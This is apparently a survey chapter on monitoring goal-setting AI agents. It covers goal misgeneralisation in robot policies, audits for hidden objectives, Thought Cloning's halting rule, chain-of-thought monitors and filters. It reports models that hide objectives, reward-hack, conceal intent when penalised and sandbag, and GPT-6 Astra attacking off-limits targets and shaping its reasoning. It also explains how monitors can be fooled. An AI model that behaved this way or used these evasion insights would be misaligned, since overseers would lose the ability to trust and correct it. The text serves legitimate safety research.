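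"Heading right" is a guess about what the CoinRun agents had learned. They might instead have learned to head for the end wall, so the researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. The agents reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, produced its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the policy had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an overseer who relied on the critic's estimates would have misjudged where the agent was heading.

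### Competence at the wrong task

An agent that blunders into a wall also misses the coin, so a low score doesn't establish goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues separate the two cases by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One is that the path came from an agent pursuing some reward, not necessarily the intended one. The other is that it came from a "device", a policy that links observations to actions by an arbitrary rule. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average over its paths:

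*p*(τ | agent) > *p*(τ | device)

The researchers calculated the probability that behaviour in a small grid came from an agent. It was more than 0.99 for a path that led straight to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 for a policy that wandered at random until it stumbled on a memorised route. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice people judge competence by watching the policy act.

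People gave the CoinRun agent its single task, so it is not autotelic, and it never declared a goal. The experiment shows how a policy can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but it does not measure how often this happens in agents that set their own goals.

### The nearest key

The same thing could happen to a goal-conditioned policy with a readable record. For example, a robot might practise goals such as "fetch the red key" in rooms with one red key and one blue key, where the key named in the goal is always the nearer one during training. *R* is correct, since it rewards the robot only for holding a key of the right colour. But the policy learns to fetch the nearer key, which it drops one time in twenty. The record would accurately show the goal "fetch the red key" and a 95% success rate, but it wouldn't show that the policy chooses the key by distance.

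An autotelic agent could create this coincidence for itself. If its goal sampler uses the room's layout to favour goals the robot can probably achieve, it will tend to select the nearer key. IMAGINE has a mild version of the problem, because the water or food that its partner supplies for "grow" goals reveals part of the goal. Hindsight relabelling could help by turning an episode in which the robot happened to fetch the far key into a training example for that goal. But a policy that has learned to fetch the nearest key produces few such episodes.

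To find out what the policy is following, an engineer can restore exactly the same room, change only the goal, and see whether the outcome changes. Call this the goal-swapping test. One way to measure the change is:

*D* = ½ Σ | *P*(*y* | *s*, *g*) − *P*(*y* | *s*, *g*′) |

Here *s* is the starting scene, *g* and *g*′ are the two goals, and the sum runs over every possible outcome *y*. *D* is 0 if the goal makes no difference to the outcome and 1 if the two goals never lead to the same outcome. A policy can change its behaviour without achieving the new goal, so the engineer also needs the success rate on *g*′.

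Suppose the red key is nearer and the engineer runs the policy 20 times with each goal. With the goal "fetch the red key", each of the four policies below brings back the red key 19 times and drops it once, so the records of those runs would look the same.

| Policy | Results for "fetch the blue key" (red / blue / no key) | *D* | Success on the blue key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows colour | 0 / 19 / 1 | 0.95 | 95% |
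| Follows distance | 19 / 0 / 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Usually follows distance | 13 / 6 / 1 | 0.30 | 30% |
| Stalls if the named key is far away | 0 / 0 / 20 | 0.95 | 0% |

For the policy that follows distance, *D* = ½(|0.95 − 0.95| + |0 − 0| + |0.05 − 0.05|) = 0. For the policy that follows colour, *D* = ½(0.95 + 0.95 + 0) = 0.95.

Twenty runs are only enough to detect large failures. A policy with no successes in 20 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%. Two batches of runs will also differ slightly by chance, so the engineer should run the same goal in two batches to see how large *D* is when nothing has changed.

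Swapping goals can also miss a failure. If the red key always hangs on the left hook and the blue key on the right, the policy may have learned that "red" means "reach left", in which case it would pass the test without detecting either key. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes this pattern in robot policies, where the instruction selects a familiar movement, and distinguishes it from ignoring the instruction altogether. To detect this, the engineer also has to move the keys, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

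### Robots that carry on with the old task

Researchers have run versions of this test on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Many of the experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Most of its layouts have only one task, so a model can learn what to do from the arrangement of the table, just as the imaginary robot learned from distance.

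*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, including changes to the lighting, the camera angle and the wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction lowered success by about 25 percentage points on average, the second smallest drop of the seven. But OpenVLA-OFT, one of the best models, did about as well on tasks that involved picking out an object when the instruction was deleted entirely, so the relatively small drop may not mean that the models understood paraphrases well.

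The researchers then swapped the goals. Where the usual instruction was to pick up the alphabet soup, for example, they asked for the tomato sauce, which was also on the table. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to continue with the original task.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also counted how often the robot completed the old task after receiving a new instruction. They wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO's layouts, some with added objects that the models had not seen in LIBERO training.

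| Model | Usual instruction: success | No instruction: success | New instruction: success | New instruction: old task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

π0 is the interesting case. It does badly without an instruction, so it must be using the words for something, but it still completes the old task in nearly half of the runs that ask for a new one. Needing an instruction is evidently not the same as following it.

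These averages also give a rough lower limit for *D*, if the old tasks are about equally hard in both sets of runs. OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task 97.1% of the time when asked to and 78.6% when asked for something else, so *D* is at least about 0.19. The new instruction changed the robot's behaviour in some runs, but the robot almost never did what the instruction described.

Lack of skill could explain part of the failure, since the robots had practised the new tasks little or not at all. To test this, Fang and colleagues removed the object used in the old task from one set of scenes and left the new instructions unchanged. Average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%. The robots could do more of the new tasks than their first results suggested, because the familiar object had distracted them.

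The models also did much worse without instructions when the scene didn't reveal the task. In one part of LIBERO, where several tasks use the same scene, π0.5 succeeded 10.2% of the time with no instruction. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) extends this idea to a benchmark where many tasks share each layout. If a scene has *k* equally tested tasks, a policy that ignores the instruction can succeed on at most 1/*k* of the runs. By the same reasoning, a robot that fetches the right key half the time in a two-key room may not be using the goal.

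Hou and Zhao found that π0.5 succeeded on 93.8% of the original tasks and 21.4% of their 59 new ones. The robot succeeded in 29.3% of runs when they named a different object, but failed in all 260 runs when they changed only the destination, for example from the plate to the stove. An overseer who tested the robot only by swapping objects would have learned very little about whether it attended to destinations, so the test has to cover each part of a goal that matters.

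### Whether more variety fixes it

The remedy that worked in CoinRun has been less effective here. Hou and Zhao fine-tuned π0.5 on a single new task, and success on it rose from 3.75% to 90%, which they attribute to memorisation. When they trained on five new tasks and one original task, success on the new tasks reached 28%, but it was only 4% when they included all 40 original tasks. The comparison with CoinRun isn't quite fair, because the remedy there used about 2,000 levels (2% of 100,000), whereas the six-task experiment used 300 demonstrations. But robot demonstrations are expensive, so the small number is realistic.

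Fang and colleagues tried a method that needs no new demonstrations. The controller calculates the robot's next movements with the instruction, *a*₁, and without it, *a*₀, and then exaggerates the difference:

*a* = *a*₀ + ω(*a*₁ − *a*₀)

With ω = 1.5, the robot moves one and a half times as far from its default as the instruction alone would take it. The best version, which trained a separate model to supply the default, raised π0.5's success on new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut completions of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. The robot still did the wrong task more often than the right one. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* objects that removing the whole instruction affects both finding the named object in the image and recalling a familiar movement, so exaggerating the difference may strengthen both.

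The problem also occurs on a physical robot. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of a task with the middle of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The robot touched the correct cup in 20% of trials when asked for the left one and 30% when asked for the right one. These percentages are imprecise because each instruction had only ten trials. The same model did better with a cube and a basketball it had not seen in fine-tuning, succeeding in 50% and 60% of trials, so even a single model does not neglect all instructions equally.

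People wrote the instructions for all these robots, so the experiments don't measure how often autotelic agents misgeneralise their goals either. But they are relevant to agents that write goals in English and pass them to a separate robot policy. Such an agent could log the goal "pick up the tomato sauce" while the arm picked up the soup. A correct *R* would record a failure, but only after the arm had moved.

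### Inside the maze network

The goal-swapping test uses only the policy's behavior, and an overseer might hope to learn more by examining the network's internals. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a network with 3.5 million weights, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region at the top right.

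They first studied the policy's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the path forked between the cheese and the top right corner. Always guessing that the policy would go for the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, was right 82.4% of the time. The policy seems to have had two goals and to have switched between them partly according to how close the cheese was. "Get the cheese" would therefore have described its goal accurately in only some of the mazes.

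Next, they looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an image of the maze. Halfway through the network, these form 128 grids, or channels, and 11 of them appeared on visual inspection to track the cheese. To check, the researchers replaced the values in those channels with values from another maze. The policy's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

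The researchers could also steer the policy by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value, which often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze as if the cheese were there. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so they conclude that the network contained other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found.

By examining the network's internals, the researchers found a place where an engineer can change the agent's goal without retraining, which they could not have found by watching its behaviour alone. But they had to know what to look for. The agent's behaviour had already suggested two candidate goals, and the maze was simple enough for a person to recognise the cheese in a grid of activations. The channels they identified also relate to the intended goal. The researchers did not locate the mechanism that sent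 the agent to the corner, which an overseer would most want to find.

More recent work applies similar methods to robot policies. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, gave altered instructions to π0.5 and another model, GR00T N1.7. They then copied activations from a run with the original instruction into the altered run, one layer at a time. If copying a layer's activations brings the predicted movement closer to the original demonstration, that layer carries information from the instruction, and this information affects what the robot does.

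Both models reacted strongly when the researchers deleted the instruction or reversed a direction such as "left", but much less when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. That weak reaction is a warning sign, because a robot should stop or ask for help if it can't see the object. In GR00T the effect was mainly in early layers that connect the instruction and images to the movements, while in π0.5 it was spread over the earliest and some later layers. Engineers would therefore have to work out where to look in each model separately.

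The strong reaction to a missing instruction is compatible with Fang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 completed about half of its tasks without one. Wulff and Cangelosi measured changes in predicted movements at individual moments, and a robot can move differently and still finish a familiar task. They also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so when an instruction changed from "left" to "right", a correct response would count as a deviation, just as a confused one would. As they acknowledge, their experiments show whether and where language influences the robot's actions, but not whether the model interprets it correctly. *D* has a similar limitation when reported without the success rate.

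### Searching for a hidden objective

Changing the goal works only if the policy takes the goal as an input. A model could also have an undisclosed objective that nobody gave it as an input. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this, then asked four teams who didn't know the secret to investigate. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide, but four teams are too few for a reliable comparison of methods, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

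Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator instead of people and 56 models instead of one. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been trained to be less likely to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always converse with the model and usually had one additional tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right, which is a generous standard.

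| Access | What the investigator found |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | The hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0%, depending on the type of prompt |
| Conversation, plus tools that read or alter activations | 46.9% on the easiest models, where conversation alone found 40.2%; no average gain on the models with the strongest training against confessing |

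The tools that work on activations include sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can often label. In one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found this scepticism once in 16 attempts by conversation, eight times with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 times with activation oracles. But the best prompting tools found it 15 times without using the models' activations.

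One case resembles the goal-swapping test. A model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that work on activations helped reveal this. But when one of the prompting tools had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator needed this clue to know what to change. It then varied the user's supposed employer across AI companies, compared how the model responded, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

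The activations often contained useful evidence that the investigator failed to use. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to test cases. The sparse autoencoder highlighted features about the format of such problems, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of such evidence, and Haiku 4.5 was a small model, so the figures probably understate how useful the tools can be.

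Conversation has its own limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel but found only seven of ten planted behaviours.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests that some models are easier to audit partly because they put their biases into words more often. The researchers gave models hidden biases and measured how often each model did this. An auditor without access to the models' internals tended to discover the bias more often in models that verbalized it more (a correlation of 0.79). An auditor who relies on conversation will therefore tend to do worst with models whose output reveals least about what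 they are doing.

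## Thought Cloning and reasoning models: stopping an agent on the strength of what it writes

Engineers can train an agent to write down its plan before each action, so that an overseer can stop it if the plan is unacceptable. An auditor who questions a finished model, by contrast, depends on what its answers reveal. *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) tried the first approach in a small simulated world more than a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The agent is primitive by current standards, but its halting rule is simple enough to examine closely.

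### An agent that copies a solver's plans

Ordinary imitation learning, or behavioural cloning, trains an agent to copy a demonstrator's actions. Thought Cloning trains it to copy the demonstrator's thoughts as well. Hu and Clune hope that agents will eventually learn from videos of people talking while they work or play games, but they generated synthetic data for their own experiments.

Hu and Clune used BabyAI, a grid world of nine rooms with coloured balls, keys, boxes and doors. The agent receives a mission such as "put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key". It sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares in front of it, and walls and closed doors block its view, so it usually has to search. BabyAI comes with a hand-written solver that can work out the steps for any mission. Hu and Clune wrote rules that translate the solver's internal state into English at each step,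 such as "open red door to explore", and recorded a million demonstrations. To make the data more realistic, they occasionally inserted a random thought with a few random actions.

The agent has two parts. The thought generator receives the mission, the observations so far and the agent's earlier thoughts, and writes the next thought. The action generator receives that thought along with the mission and the observations, and chooses an action. Training minimises the sum, over all steps of a demonstration, of:

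−2 log *P*(thought) − log *P*(action)

Here *P*(thought) and *P*(action) are the probabilities the agent assigns to the solver's actual thought and action. The sum is smallest when the agent predicts both well, and the factor of 2 gives the thoughts more weight.

People set the missions, so the agent, like Director, is autotelic only in its intermediate goals. Unlike MAGELLAN's goals, its thoughts include a purpose. The agent might open a red door to explore or because the mission requires it, and it words the thought differently in each case.

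### Words against vectors

Thought Cloning learned faster than behavioural cloning and completed more missions by the end of training. It also beat an agent that had almost the same architecture but trained only on the solver's actions, with its thought generator passing a vector to the action generator instead of words. Hu and Clune ran each method five times, and both comparisons at the end of training gave a *p*-value of 0.008. That is about the lowest value a two-sided test of this kind can give with five runs per method, so every Thought Cloning run apparently outperformed every run of the alternatives.

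This result doesn't separate the effect of using words instead of latent goals from the effect of learning from the solver's thoughts, which the comparison agent never did. Hu and Clune designed that agent to check whether Thought Cloning did better only because it had more parameters, and it works well for that purpose. A test of words against vectors would have to give both agents the same information about the solver's plans, as words for one and vectors for the other.

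Readable thoughts also helped the researchers work out what to change during development, when a falling success rate would have shown only that something was wrong. An early version often got stuck, and in one episode it kept writing "pickup blue box to complete putnext mission" until it ran out of time. The researchers realised that its action generator had trained only on the solver's correct thoughts, so the agent had never practised recovering from a wrong one. When they switched abruptly to training on the agent's own thoughts, it produced nonsense such as "pickup door door", but a gradual switch worked.

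### The declaration score and the halting rule

To measure whether the thoughts predict behaviour, Hu and Clune introduced the Future Action Declaration Score:

score = (declared actions other than navigation) / (all actions other than navigation)

An action counts as declared if the agent mentions it in its thoughts beforehand. The scores cover picking up and dropping objects, and opening, closing and unlocking doors. Hu and Clune describe the scores as near-perfect, even on missions much longer or more complex than most of those in training.

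They then used the thoughts to stop the agent. Their halting rule, which they call Precrime Intervention, ends the episode as soon as the agent writes a thought that describes a forbidden action. It requires no change to the agent's weights, so an overseer can forbid something after training, or forbid different things in different places. The researchers tested three prohibitions, one at a time:

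- touching any red item
- picking up any ball
- picking up the object that the mission tells the agent to pick up

The last test is the hardest, because both the mission and the agent's training push it towards the forbidden action. Over five runs, the rule eliminated almost all unsafe behaviour in all three tests.

The researchers counted only the episodes in which the agent did something forbidden. A rule that halted every episode at the first step would score perfectly on that measure, so an overseer would also need to know how often a rule stops an agent that is doing nothing wrong. The AutoRT team reported this kind of error for their filter.

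The rule also has to work quickly. In one of the solver's demonstrations, the thought about picking up the green key first appears seven steps before the solver has the key, but "pickup blue key" appears on the same step as the action. A program can check each thought before passing it to the action generator, which a person watching a screen could not do in time.

### What a near-perfect score leaves out

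The score ignores navigation, which is most of what the agent does. In the same demonstration, only about 11 of the 213 steps involve anything other than moving or turning. Yet Hu and Clune's example of a dangerous thought, a driver's plan to run a red light, is about navigation, so an agent could get a perfect score without ever mentioning such a plan.

Apart from the inserted noise, the thoughts the agent copied also described the solver's plans accurately, because the solver's internal state determined what it did next. The experiment shows that an agent can learn this accuracy by imitation and keep it on harder missions. People who talk while playing a game are less reliable, since they forget to mention things and make up reasons afterwards. Hu and Clune acknowledge that an agent trained on human thoughts could learn to give "false yet persuasive rationalizations", and warn against treating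 the method as a comprehensive safety solution.

Even an accurate declaration may not cause the action that follows it. The action generator receives the mission and the scene directly, so it could ignore the thought and reach for the green key anyway. Hu and Clune have some evidence against this. When they replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's, the agent succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest missions, so the thoughts clearly affect what it does. But the solver's thoughts always serve the mission. A stronger test would be a version of the goal-swapping test in which an engineer inserts the thought "pickup red ball" when the mission is to fetch the green key. If the agent still fetches the green key, its thoughts have less control over its actions than one would infer from the declaration score.

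A halting rule can work even if the written sentence does not control the action, provided that the sentence reliably appears first. Steering an agent by editing its thoughts requires that the thoughts control its actions. This control also matters for halting if training continues, because a sentence that plays no part in producing the action can become inaccurate without making the agent any worse at its task.

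### Why reasoning models write down their intentions

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. It has no truthful solver to copy. In the simplest form of this training, the reward depends only on the final result, so the model can write whatever helps it earn that reward.

That freedom is useful to an overseer, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. If training doesn't reward the text for looking good, the text can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave. A second program, the monitor, can read the text and block the action or refer it to a person.

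Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect relevant information in the text. One is that models need to write to solve hard problems. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, processes each word through a fixed series of layers. A late layer can't send its results back to an earlier one unless the model writes a word, which then passes through all the layers again. Long chains of reasoning therefore have to go through the text. The other reason is that models often write down their reasoning on easier problems too, out of habit. This is less dependable, because a model could drop the habit and still solve the problem.

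In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor could catch misbehaviour more effectively by reading a model's reasoning than by watching its actions alone. Korbak and colleagues recount that models exploiting flaws in their reward functions often write something as plain as "Let's hack". Without that sentence, the code that follows might look like a mistake. The OpenAI researchers also found that penalising a model for such text during training led it to conceal its intent.

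Training can affect a model's written reasoning even when that reasoning isn't graded directly. If developers reward answers for pleasing people, the reasoning may change too, because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues point out that using a monitor to find and repair flawed training tasks could, over several generations, favour models whose faults the monitor misses. They accept that some forms of training on reasoning might improve a model's behaviour enough to be worth a small loss of information. But they insist that harmless-looking text is weak evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without writing anything.

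### How informative the text is now

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to grade reasoning on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). These are close to two of the conditions for a goal record, clear meaning and completeness. A text can score well on both and still describe reasoning that the model didn't use.

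Tests of faithfulness look for that mismatch. Researchers typically add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer, and check whether the model acknowledges the hint when it affects its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that several models acknowledged hints in their reasoning but hardly ever in the answers users see.

| Model | Acknowledged the hint in its reasoning | Acknowledged the hint in its answer |
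|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A goal that a language model writes for itself resembles its answer more than its reasoning, because the goal is a finished product that the model passes to another part of the system. An overseer who reads only the goals may therefore miss the reasoning that led to them, such as the passage about outsmarting people that Llama wrote while training with Absolute Zero.

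The overall faithfulness figure in *Lie to Me* depends heavily on the scoring method. A method that combined keyword patterns with a language model classified 82.6% of the cases as faithful, while another language model classified only 69.7% as faithful. The gap was widest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that put social pressure on the model. Some of the disagreement may arise because a model can mention the user's opinion without stating that the opinion influenced its answer. Anyone comparing faithfulness scores from different papers should first check that the papers used the same scoring standard.

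The most detailed recent measurements come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company published with its newest flagship model in September. OpenAI had a monitor answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a change to the prompt had influenced its answer. The monitor saw either the reasoning, the actions and final answers, or everything. OpenAI combined two rates into a single score:

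score = (share of real cases detected) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that detects eight in ten real cases and clears nine in ten innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, so this measure penalises indiscriminate halting, which Hu and Clune's count would not have revealed.

Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of text, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When it wrote more, most of the gap closed. In one set of health questions, however, longer reasoning didn't help. When the researchers changed the prompt, Astra's answers shifted, but in its reasoning it gave what looked like an independent justification. Yet in its final answers on the same test, Astra acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had in its own. An engineer who can log either the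 reasoning or the final answers, but not both, can't assume that the reasoning is always the better choice.

Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold in length. This weakens the argument from necessity, which guarantees useful text only for tasks that a model can't complete without writing out its reasoning.

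### Control over the reasoning text

Researchers have also measured how well models can follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase letters. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to mislead an overseer who reads it. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities reported reassuring results. The 13 models they tested followed such instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, according to Business Standard.

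Six months later, that reassurance no longer held for OpenAI's own model, Astra. In reasoning texts of between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI compared texts of similar length because long ones are harder to control, so these figures are not exactly comparable with the March ones, but the increase from one model to the next is still very large.

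OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, but it is "fairly confident" that this training included no significant direct grading of the reasoning. If that is right, leaving reasoning text out of the reward isn't enough to keep it informative, and developers have to keep measuring how informative it is.

A model that can control its written reasoning can't necessarily use it to conceal what it is doing. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) leaves open whether models with more control over their reasoning are harder to monitor. In its experiments, instructions about the reasoning made compliant opening words more likely, but the models' stock openings still dominated. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company's most worrying results came largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could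 hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, and infers that the danger may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls OpenAI's claims about what Astra cannot do unjustified. Failing to find an ability is weaker evidence than finding one, especially when the ability is a form of concealment. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that don't depend on reading their reasoning.

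### When the text mentions the rule and the agent breaks it

OpenAI now runs something like Hu and Clune's halting rule on a much larger scale. Monitors check all of Astra's internal work with software tools, including its reasoning, and alert people who can stop it. Before the launch, the company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

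Some of that fall could reflect less revealing text rather than better behaviour, since the monitor relies partly on the reasoning. Astra also did better on tests that avoid this problem by scoring actions directly. In one, the researchers placed a forbidden shortcut beside a very difficult hacking exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to use it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. But Astra also wrote more often that it might be in a test, so neither result reliably shows how it behaves when it thinks it isn't being tested.

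Reasoning text can also mislead a reader about what an agent will do next. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which it appeared to have internet access. In runs the institute considered likely to provoke trouble, Astra always considered in its reasoning what the exercise allowed, yet it still often attacked targets outside those limits. A reader who saw it weighing the rules might have expected it to obey them. Astra also often wrote that the environment might be simulated, sometimes with good reason, so the institute is still investigating whether it would do the same to a real target.

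Changing the instructions made far more difference than the model's own deliberation. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The instructions that didn't mention it had the same weakness as LMA3's "serve a meal", which set no condition on the other ingredients. A halting rule should therefore check the proposed action against written limits, and not treat the agent's mention of those limits as evidence that it will respect them.

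### Filtering goals without training the agent to pass

Experience with reasoning text suggests that overseers should keep rejecting bad goals separate from training the goal sampler to stop proposing them, though they will be tempted to do both. MacDermott explains why in the Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*.

He imagines developers with many ideas for training a well-behaved model, of which only one in ten works. They also have a test that 90% of well-behaved models pass and 90% of the others fail. If they use the test only at the end, and discard every model that fails until one passes, the probability that this model is well behaved is:

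(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Now suppose they penalise each model during training for failing the test, and a badly behaved model needs only a small change to pass. MacDermott expects the probability to stay at about 10%, because the training would mostly turn models that fail the test into equally bad models that pass. He concedes that this second figure is a judgement rather than a calculation.

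The same reasoning applies to goals. Suppose a sampler proposes 100 goals, of which 10 are harmful, and a filter rejects 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Goals the agent practises | Harmful goals among them |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 10 |
| A filter that has no effect on the sampler | 82 | 1 |
| A sampler trained until all its goals pass, but with the same aims | 100 | 10 |

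The last row is the worst case. Training might instead give the sampler better aims, which would help the overseer. But in both cases the log would contain 100 goals that all passed the filter, so the overseer could no longer use the filter to tell which had happened.

Several writers think MacDermott draws the line too sharply. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of good behaviour, and that developers should choose which to train on and which to hold back. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training on imperfect measures can help produce the behaviour people want. MacDermott accepts that filtering achieves little when good models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are well behaved and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has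 only about a 2% chance of being well behaved. A commenter on his post adds that the training ideas may all succeed or fail together, in which case discarding one model and trying another idea won't help much.

These objections are weaker for written goals, at least where most proposals are already acceptable. Rejecting a goal loses one episode of practice, whereas discarding a large model wastes an entire training run. An overseer can therefore reject far more goals, and has less reason to train the sampler on the filter's output.

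Whether a filter also trains the sampler depends on how the agent learns. AutoRT's language model proposed tasks from a prompt, and nobody updated its weights when the filter rejected one. Absolute Zero's proposer loses a point for every program that fails the checks. If an engineer added a safety filter to those checks, the proposer would immediately start learning to satisfy it. The engineer should instead drop the rejected exercise without assigning it any reward. MAGELLAN is an intermediate case. If a filter always blocked a goal, MAGELLAN would stop making progress on it and gradually choose it less often, but it chooses among existing instructions and cannot reword them.

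The filter must also cover goals that the agent acquires through hindsight relabelling. Otherwise, it could block "put the mug in the bin" as a proposed goal, but the robot could still train on that goal after dropping the mug in the bin by accident.

Engineers can check whether a sampler is adapting to its filter by keeping a second filter, built differently, whose results never reach the agent in any form. They can run it on some of the goals that passed the first filter and have people review the disagreements. If more and more of these goals fail the second filter while the first shows no change, the sampler has probably begun to learn what the first filter accepts.

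## Long-running language-model agents: readable goals that drift or go unread

A second filter can reveal a change in an agent's goals only if someone keeps running it and reads the results. This is harder with agents that run day and night, because their goals, notes and standing instructions pile up faster than most people will read them. Engineers build these agents by connecting a language model to a memory and software tools. Users normally give them a task, but a small experiment from 2025 recorded what some of them did without one.

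### Agents left without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six language models as agents and told each one in its prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each agent worked in cycles, ending each cycle with a private note that became its input for the next. It could also store text in a lasting memory and send messages to a human operator, who gave minimal replies. Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles each time.

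In all 18 runs the agent found something to do. Some agents took on a project, such as designing an algorithm. Others ran experiments on their own thinking, and the rest wrote philosophy about what they were.

| Model | Runs spent on a project | Runs spent on experiments on itself | Runs spent on philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
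| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For half of these models, the name alone predicted the kind of goal the agent would choose. But Szeider ran each model only three times and used low temperatures, which make a model's output less random and so tend to make repeated runs alike. Low temperature can't be the whole explanation, since Grok ran at a temperature of zero and did something different each time. The agents chose their own topics, but the prompt partly set their attitude by describing the agent as "designed for continuous exploration". Szeider attributes the patterns to training data rather than self-awareness.

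The goals were easy to read but often too broad to be useful. One o3 agent began with the objective "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration". It chose to study ant colonies, and by the fifth cycle it had invented an algorithm in which simulated ants mark routes to avoid. It then worked out the mathematics, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by tracing through the code. The notes make each step understandable, but the original objective would have fitted almost any project. An overseer therefore needs the plan from every cycle as well as the initial goal.

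A Gemini agent tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It wrote that its first action in the next cycle would be to send the operator a message about predictability. When the cycle began, it read its stored description of itself instead. One wrong prediction isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but an engineer could easily have an agent predict its next action thousands of times and count how often it was right.

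None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. This is only mildly reassuring, because with a memory and a message channel they had little opportunity to do otherwise.

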